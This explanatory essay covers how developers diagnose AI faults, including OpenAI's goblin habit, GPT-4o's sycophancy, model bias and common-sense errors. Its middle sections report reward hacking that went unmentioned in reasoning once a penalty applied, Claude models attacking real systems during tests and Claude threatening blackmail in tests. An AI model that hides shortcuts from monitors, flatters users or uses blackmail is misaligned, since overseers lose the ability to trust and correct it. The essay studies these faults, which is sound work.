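Some faults can't be fixed by correcting a single setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer did no harm, but the habit grew from one model to the next. No test score collapsed and no training metric jumped, so the developers had no particular change to suspect.

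OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

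A bigger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time the developers looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up an internet trend.

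The developers then suspected the training that had taught the models to adopt personalities. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to one question. The two that mention goblins score 8 and 7, and the other two score 6 and 5. Training will make goblins more common, even though nobody asked for them.

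OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins came up more in tasks with higher scores. But it doesn't show whether the higher scores were due to the words or the style, since answers with goblins in them may also have been more playful in other ways. Scoring the same answers again with only the creature changed would have tested this, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

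Goblins also appeared in answers when nobody had selected the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. The developers tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For illustration, mentions might have risen from 20 to 60 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change from training under one prompt can carry over to others. OpenAI also says that developers reuse some model-written answers as examples in later training, which can reinforce the habit if those answers mention goblins. When they searched the examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

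OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers fell. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the developers found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the mentions. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction, so the tendency was evidently still in the weights.

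By Zeller's standard, this is a fairly good diagnosis. It explains why the goblins clustered where they did, and it led the developers to search the next model's training examples for creature words, which they found. It is less certain that removing the reward would stop the habit, because OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without. Even a later model free of goblins wouldn't show that removing the reward was responsible, because the company also filtered the examples, and the filter might have suppressed the habit whatever its cause.

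OpenAI traced the goblins by examining user traffic, rewards and training data, and it reports no analysis of the model's activations. Such an analysis might have helped show how the habit passed from one prompt to another, which is what OpenAI explains least. But the reward tended to give creature words higher scores, and a list of the finished model's features would not include that tendency. At most, a feature for whimsical creatures could have suggested where in training to look.

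### Changes that seemed harmless one at a time

OpenAI had been less certain about causes a year earlier, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and prompts. The software engineer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin", but compared the company's follow-up post to a good report on a service outage.

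OpenAI's follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the developers tested it alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

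Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of two proposed changes gives the flattering answer 2 extra points. The candid answer still wins by 1 point with either change alone, but loses by 1 with both. Removing either change would fix the fault, so a developer has no good way to say which one caused it.

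Looking at the model's outputs didn't prevent the release. OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it.

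OpenAI finished rolling out a model update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Restoring an old model reliably removes a new fault without a diagnosis, but it also removes whatever the update had improved.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that the changes "may have" combined to produce the fault. It published weaker evidence than in the goblin case, and gave no figures comparing how each reward scored flattering and candid answers. It again reported no analysis of activations, although other researchers have since looked inside models to study unwanted validation of users' beliefs.

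### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Developers can read this text for clues about an error, which is much easier than reading activations. The text is useful only if it describes what the model is doing, and training can change whether it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

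A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 7 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning is 6. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 4 points, less than an honest attempt, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 10, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts most.

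Something like this seems to have happened during the training described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A developer who monitored only the model's wording would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

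Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer take the reasoning into account, and the frequency of shortcut-related words stayed roughly constant. This is closer to an experiment than anything in OpenAI's two accounts, and it supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the drop in wording. The figures quoted do not explain why shortcuts themselves increased. The run was also small and not part of any released Google model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

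Penalties on behaviour can cause similar trouble. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that penalising the shortcuts an automated monitor detects may teach the model shortcuts that the monitor can't detect. Their alternative still uses the monitor, but confines what the model learns from the detected shortcuts to a separate set of weights, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some shortcuts that the monitor had missed, and the model still learnt the task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

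### Testing a suspected cause

A developer can sometimes test an explanation without retraining the model. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it and connected it to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

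The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems. It might also explain why they attacked, since the instructions said that nothing was real. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, then ran Claude Mythos 5 on the edited version. The model still took offensive actions, even though it wrote that the chance of real harm was greater. So the false instruction can't be the whole explanation, at least for that transcript. Like varying the loan applicant's months in her job, this test needs no access to weights and is easy enough to do often.

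Causes in the training data are much harder to test. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's explanation for another fault, in which Claude threatened blackmail in tests. The company believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer show it. The explanation is plausible, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the behaviour's disappearance doesn't confirm its source.

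To confirm directly that such text caused the threats, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without it and see whether the threats stopped. It would probably need several models of each kind to account for variation between random seeds. This would be very expensive for a large model, and a company that has already removed a fault has little commercial reason to pay for it. OpenAI could have run a smaller test for the goblins by repeating only the personality training without the suspect reward, but it doesn't report doing so.

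Outsiders can't easily investigate these faults themselves, because they lack the companies' rewards, user traffic and training examples. They also can't tell how often such investigations succeed, because companies choose which faults to write about, and a fault they have explained and fixed makes a better post than one they still don't understand. The goblins were also funny and fairly harmless, which must have made them easier to publish. Because the posts are selective, the lack of activation analysis in OpenAI's is little evidence of what its researchers tried.

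Better measurements during training could make some of these explanations easier to check. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Its developers, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, note that current discussion of these pressures relies mostly on qualitative arguments. They have tested the framework on several training set-ups. If it works on full-scale training, a company could estimate how strongly each reward favours a habit, such as mentioning goblins, while the model is still learning it.

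## Bias: what audits and repairs have shown

Like the goblin habit, bias against a group of people may show up only when someone compares many outputs. Suppose the lender's classifier approves 60 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 50 of 100 from another, although the two groups have the same incomes, debts and job histories. About ten people in the second group have lost a loan because of the bias, but the 50 refusals don't show which ten. Each refusal could pass for a borderline case, so a developer has no clear failure to reproduce.

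An auditor can get round this by submitting the same application twice and changing only a detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as a name. In a 2020 article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination. Most aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are harder to change than a name.

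The auditor can also compare outcomes for real people, but this requires a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures conflict. Suppose the lender's model scores each applicant's chance of repaying as either 80% or 20%, and the lender approves only those with 80%. In one group 50 of 100 people get the higher score, and in another 20 of 100 do. The scores are accurate in both groups. In the first group, 40 + 10 = 50 people would repay, and the lender approves 40 of them, or 80%. In the second, 16 + 16 = 32 would repay, and the lender approves 16 of them, or 50%. The model is fair if fairness means that scores are equally accurate for everyone, but badly biased if it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Loftus, Russell and colleagues, in a 2018 review in the same reader, cite proofs that a model can meet both standards only in special cases,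 such as when it makes no errors.

Deleting the applicant's ethnic group from the inputs is the obvious repair, but it often fails because other inputs are proxies that carry much of the same information. Loftus and colleagues point out that an address can predict race fairly accurately, and a person's vocabulary may reveal their gender or upbringing. If past loan officers favoured one group, a classifier trained to match their decisions will have a lower loss when it gives weight to the postcode. Without the ethnic group column, the model will rely more on whatever overlaps with it, as with tax and salary.

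### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

A biased system sometimes produces an output that anyone can see is wrong. A couple of months after Google released its Photos app in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from applying that label to anything and promised to fix the problem.

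Eight years later, reporters for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) tested the app on 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Searches for cats and kangaroos worked. Searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, although the collection included pictures of all of them. Apple's app had the same gap, except that a search for "gorilla" found pictures in which the word was visible, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. A Google spokesman said the company had blocked the labels because their benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

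Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people, and that too few staff had tested the feature before its release to catch the mistake. Their diagnosis is plausible but rests on recollection. Google said it had since diversified its image collections, as the diagnosis would suggest, but outsiders could not tell whether this had worked because the block hid the result. Google Lens, a related tool, did not name a gorilla in a photograph but returned other pictures of gorillas. So the software could probably recognise the animal by 2023, but this doesn't show how often it would still have mistaken a person for a gorilla.

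Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label, at least for a while. She said that with billions of users, even very rare glitches will appear. If better training cut the error to one in 100 million photographs of people, and users uploaded a billion such photographs a day, the app would still make the mistake ten times a day. Blocking the label prevented the output, but it removed a feature and did not repair the model. A person familiar with Google's Nest security camera said that it, too, later confused some Black people with animals during internal testing. Google hurried to fix that before the product reached users.

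### Amazon's list of terms

Amazon tried to repair a biased model by editing it. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which scored applicants from one to five stars. Each model recognised about 50,000 terms from past résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

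By 2015, Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The models also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to include in a list of gendered words. An engineer could check 50,000 terms one at a time, but they form about 1.25 billion pairs, and two terms together may indicate gender when neither does alone.

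Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random, so the company had little reason to keep debugging it, and the shutdown doesn't prove that the bias was impossible to fix. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

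### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

In another case, researchers found the cause of a bias and tested a correction. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one that affected millions of patients and did not take race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for the programme.

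Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Among those who scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' costs the following year, and most of the disparity disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If two people have four conditions each, and one will cost $9,000 next year and the other $7,200, an accurate prediction of cost ranks the second person lower, though both are equally ill. To explain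 the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to how the health system treats Black patients.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Training target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
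|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three were reasonable predictors of every outcome, yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the third.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a trial, and the paper describes releasing an improved algorithm only as a goal. The paper's best-known figure, that the proportion of Black patients among those selected automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation rather than a retrained algorithm.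 In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill.

Comparing the algorithm's scores first with cost and then with health showed where the fault lay, without anyone having to examine the weights. Examining them might not have helped, because they predicted cost fairly accurately. The mistake was treating cost as a measure of need, a choice people had made before training began. The diagnosis also correctly predicted what would happen if the target changed.

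Obermeyer and colleagues needed more than the algorithm's outputs, though. They also knew its target and had its inputs, along with medical records that showed how ill the patients were. They observe that auditors without such access can document a disparity but can only guess at its mechanism.

### Bias that survives its own measurement

Language models learn from text written by a great many people, some of them prejudiced, so there may be no single target or column to correct. Early repairs focused on what the models had learnt. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists. Subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" gives a gender direction. Multiplying a word's numbers by the corresponding numbers in that direction, and adding the results, gives a score for how male or female the word's associations are. To remove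 bias, one group of researchers set this score to zero for every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Another group trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could leave out.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that both methods left much of the bias behind. A toy embedding with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. Let the first number be the gender score:

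- nurse: (−0.6, 0.8)
- receptionist: (−0.5, 0.7)
- engineer: (0.6, −0.8)

Setting the first number to zero removes all the bias that the score can measure. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", because the second number separates them in the same way.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words in the real embeddings that had the strongest gender scores before the repair, and had a computer sort them into two clusters by similarity. With the first method, the clusters matched the words' original gender associations 99.9% of the time before the repair and 92.5% after it. With the second, the match fell from 100% to 85.6%. They also trained a classifier, in effect a probe, on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 88.88% with the first method, and only from 98.65% to 96.53% with the second.

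These embeddings are old technology, and Gonen and Goldberg did not test any decisions. They argue only that a résumé classifier built on the repaired embeddings could easily use the remaining gender information. Still, their result is a warning that removing the bias researchers can see, in this case along the gender direction, may leave other bias in place.

### Judging people by dialect

Something similar may have happened in language models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which volunteers hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, such as "I be so happy" and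 "I am so happy". The prompt was something like "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers compared how likely the models were to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

The models associated African American English with traits more negative than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in any of the comparison surveys, the earliest from 1933. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

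Most of these models had positive associations when the researchers asked about African Americans by name. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the traits linked to African Americans by name rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For traits linked to the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. A developer who tested only prompts that named the group would have concluded that the training on ratings was reducing the bias. Larger models were also less prejudiced when the prompt named the group, but more prejudiced when it gave only the dialect.

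The courtroom tasks are artificial, since nobody tries a defendant on one tweet, and the newest model tested was GPT-4. Later studies have found the dialect effect again. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which newer models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard version more favorably on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate margins. The gaps generally widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job candidates. For DeepSeek's model, the average effect was about 52% larger.

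Whether training has dealt with prejudice is less clear when the group is named. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling the models which dialect they were reading often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of training on human feedback, used Hofmann and colleagues' method and found unfavourable associations with African Americans in every model it tested when the group was named. The first result doesn't directly contradict the 2024 findings, because labelling a dialect differs from naming a racial group, but the second is harder to reconcile with them.

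Kondapally and colleagues also tried to repair the bias by training Meta's model to give the African American English version of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, including intelligence. In side-by-side ratings, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

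### Names give the opposite result

Audits that use names instead of dialect have found quite different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of made-up candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview.

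For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, the White candidate alone got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A large experiment with real employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Among the 13 models from 2024 onwards, none significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men.

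Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. They didn't test this, and the starting point of the trend is uncertain because only one model dates from 2023. An average gap can also hide a lot of inconsistency. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or about 15%. Roughly 2,180 favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the White one, so most of these differences cancelled out. The model may have been reacting to particular names as much as to race.

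Llama 3.1 8B is also the Meta model that Kondapally and colleagues tested, and it rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent and less articulate. The same model can therefore favour Black applicants when their names signal their race and disadvantage them when their writing does. This might be because developers have known for years that auditors swap names, though neither study shows this. Racial bias in a language model doesn't seem to be a single defect that a developer could find and remove.

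Neither audit examined a hiring product in use. Gao and colleagues mention a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Workday sells AI screening software to most large US companies. The direction of bias in a general-purpose model is weak evidence about bias in such a product, because the direction may depend on the instructions and other details that surround each application.

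### Editing directions for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much those details matter. They also compared two repairs, changing only the prompt and changing the model's activations. For the prompt repair, they used four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple test, where a model saw a résumé and a short task description, these instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates below about 2 percentage points.

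The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite the same instructions. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

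The models' written reasoning didn't reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

For the second repair, they took a separate set of artificial examples and averaged the model's activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction for race, and the same procedure gives one for gender. If u is that direction with its length set to 1, and v is the model's activations at some point, then v·u measures how far the activations lie towards one group or the other. The edit is

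new v = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black candidates average 3 along the direction and White candidates average 1, then b is 2. An activation that measures 2.7 loses 0.7 and one that measures 1.2 gains 0.8, so both end up at 2. Karvonen and Marks applied this at every layer and every token.

Across four open models, the edit usually brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in settings where the instructions had failed. It also worked when the researchers tested a proxy for race by removing names and adding membership of an alumni group, from either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed the difference, even though its directions were derived from artificial examples that didn't involve colleges. Amazon's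 engineers had to neutralise terms one by one, whereas this edit acts on something that several cues seem to share.

The side effects were modest. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give valid answers.

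This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help repair a bias, because the researchers measured decisions. It also partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's worry. Some information about race may well remain in the edited activations, but little of it affected who got an interview in these tests. Such repairs don't always work this well. An earlier attempt by other researchers roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

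Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias without knowing why a company description produced it. They suspected phrases about diversity in Meta's culture description, but deleting those phrases left the bias about the same. They couldn't edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because the method needs access to activations, which an employer that rents a commercial model normally lacks. The résumés all came from information technology, and the tests generally lacked detailed job descriptions. Even a gap of 2 points could affect many people at a large employer.

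The method also covers only attributes that someone has thought to list. The researchers edited directions for race and gender, with two groups for each, but had none for age or disability. None of these studies tested whether neutralising the race direction would also reduce dialect bias, although the result with colleges gives some reason to try it.

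## Common-sense errors: what tests and internal analysis have shown

Most people recognise a common-sense error on sight, whereas a biased loan refusal can pass for a borderline case. If someone asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away and it recommends walking, they would arrive without the car. The failure is also easy to reproduce, but it is hard to work out what else the model will get wrong.

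As with the loan classifier, there is no line of code to correct. If training never taught a language model something, there may be no faulty part to find either. There is also no limit to the facts a model needs, so developers can test individual cases but cannot list them all. For example, the car must be at the tyre shop to get new tyres, but someone who only wants a gift card from the car wash can leave it at home. Training a model to answer "drive" to the original question might correct its answer to the tyre question, leave that answer unchanged, or make the model tell the gift-card buyer to drive too.

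Some gaps have a clear boundary. Marcus describes experiments from 1997 in which he trained small networks to output the same binary number they received. The training examples were all even, and the networks failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), for instance, they output 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had never had to switch on during training. With that diagnosis, we can predict exactly which inputs will fail. Common-sense errors rarely share such a simple feature.

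### From polyester salads to trick questions

In 2018 Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on common sense. He quoted three questions from a review he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis: whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether a polyester shirt could be a salad ingredient, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin. People answer these without special training, by combining knowledge from very different sources. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried such questions on a deep network. He took people's ability to answer them as a sign that AI would need entirely different tools alongside deep learning.

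In 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tried common-sense questions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. In one prompt, someone with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

Newer models have largely overcome those failures. *BrainBench* (2026), itself a set of commonsense brainteasers, notes that the best models come close to human performance on most established tests of common sense, so researchers have had to write harder ones. One of these, SimpleBench, has over 200 questions on space and time, social situations and tricks of wording. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. An older copy of the SimpleBench page lists 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, and 76.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Claude Fable 5 later reached 81.9%, and a summary by Tabbit gives 86.6% for Fable 5.1 and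 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. The lead over humans means little because, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the nine people answered only some of the questions, but the top two scores are more than double o1-preview's.

### Walk or drive?

The car-wash question spread on social media in February 2026. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reported that most of the models failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

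Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six prompts. With the question alone, the model never recommended driving, the correct answer. Adding details about the car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%, and combining all the additions raised it to 100%. According to Jo, the four-part structure helps because it makes the model state the goal before it answers.

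If so, the same instruction should also work elsewhere, but it doesn't do so reliably. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given the instruction alone. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, the success rates fell to 0% and 30%. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tried the original prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It recommended walking, the wrong answer, in 85% of sampled answers to the bare question and in 100% with the structured prompt.

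Letting Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering hardly helped either. In the first run, 31 answers hit a length limit while the model was still reasoning, so they had no recommendation to count. Most of the apparent improvement disappeared once Jo raised the limit.

### Right answers that don't depend on the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, got further by varying the distance. They took seven open models and computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

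score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score means the model prefers walking. They measured it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, its car-wash score would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. None of the seven behaved like that. Instead, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, only lower:

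car-wash score ≈ coffee-shop score − a roughly constant amount

Suppose a model's coffee-shop score is 8 at 50 metres and 4 at 2 kilometres, and the constant is 5. Its car-wash score is then 3 at 50 metres, so it recommends walking, and −1 at 2 kilometres, so it recommends driving. Six of the models failed in this way and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was 0.9, and a reduction of about 2.5 brought its car-wash score to about −1.6, which favours driving.

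This is a fairly good diagnosis by Zeller's standard, because it predicts the distances at which each model will fail. Li and colleagues obtained it from output probabilities, without examining any activations. The diagnosis doesn't explain why training made the reduction so small, or how to make it larger.

It also shows that a correct answer can be poor evidence of common sense. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by one small edit. Someone moving a couch needs a vehicle, for example, but someone moving a lamp may not. They scored each model by

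selectivity = share of cautious choices when needed − share when not needed

A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-5.4 made it 92% of the time when it was needed and 31% of the time when it wasn't. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.876, scored slightly higher than the human raters' 0.867, and those raters had also helped to select the scenarios. The models, as they stood in July 2026, still did worst when an object had to be at the destination. Asked about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

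Rewording mattered in these broader tests too. In a separate set of 19 scenarios, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong misleading cue to 84.3% with a weak one. General instructions helped much less. Li and colleagues tested three of them on four models, including an instruction to list the conditions a goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often when caution was unnecessary. Its accuracy on the original kind of question barely changed, so a developer who tested only those questions would not have noticed the problem.

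### Missing facts and unused facts

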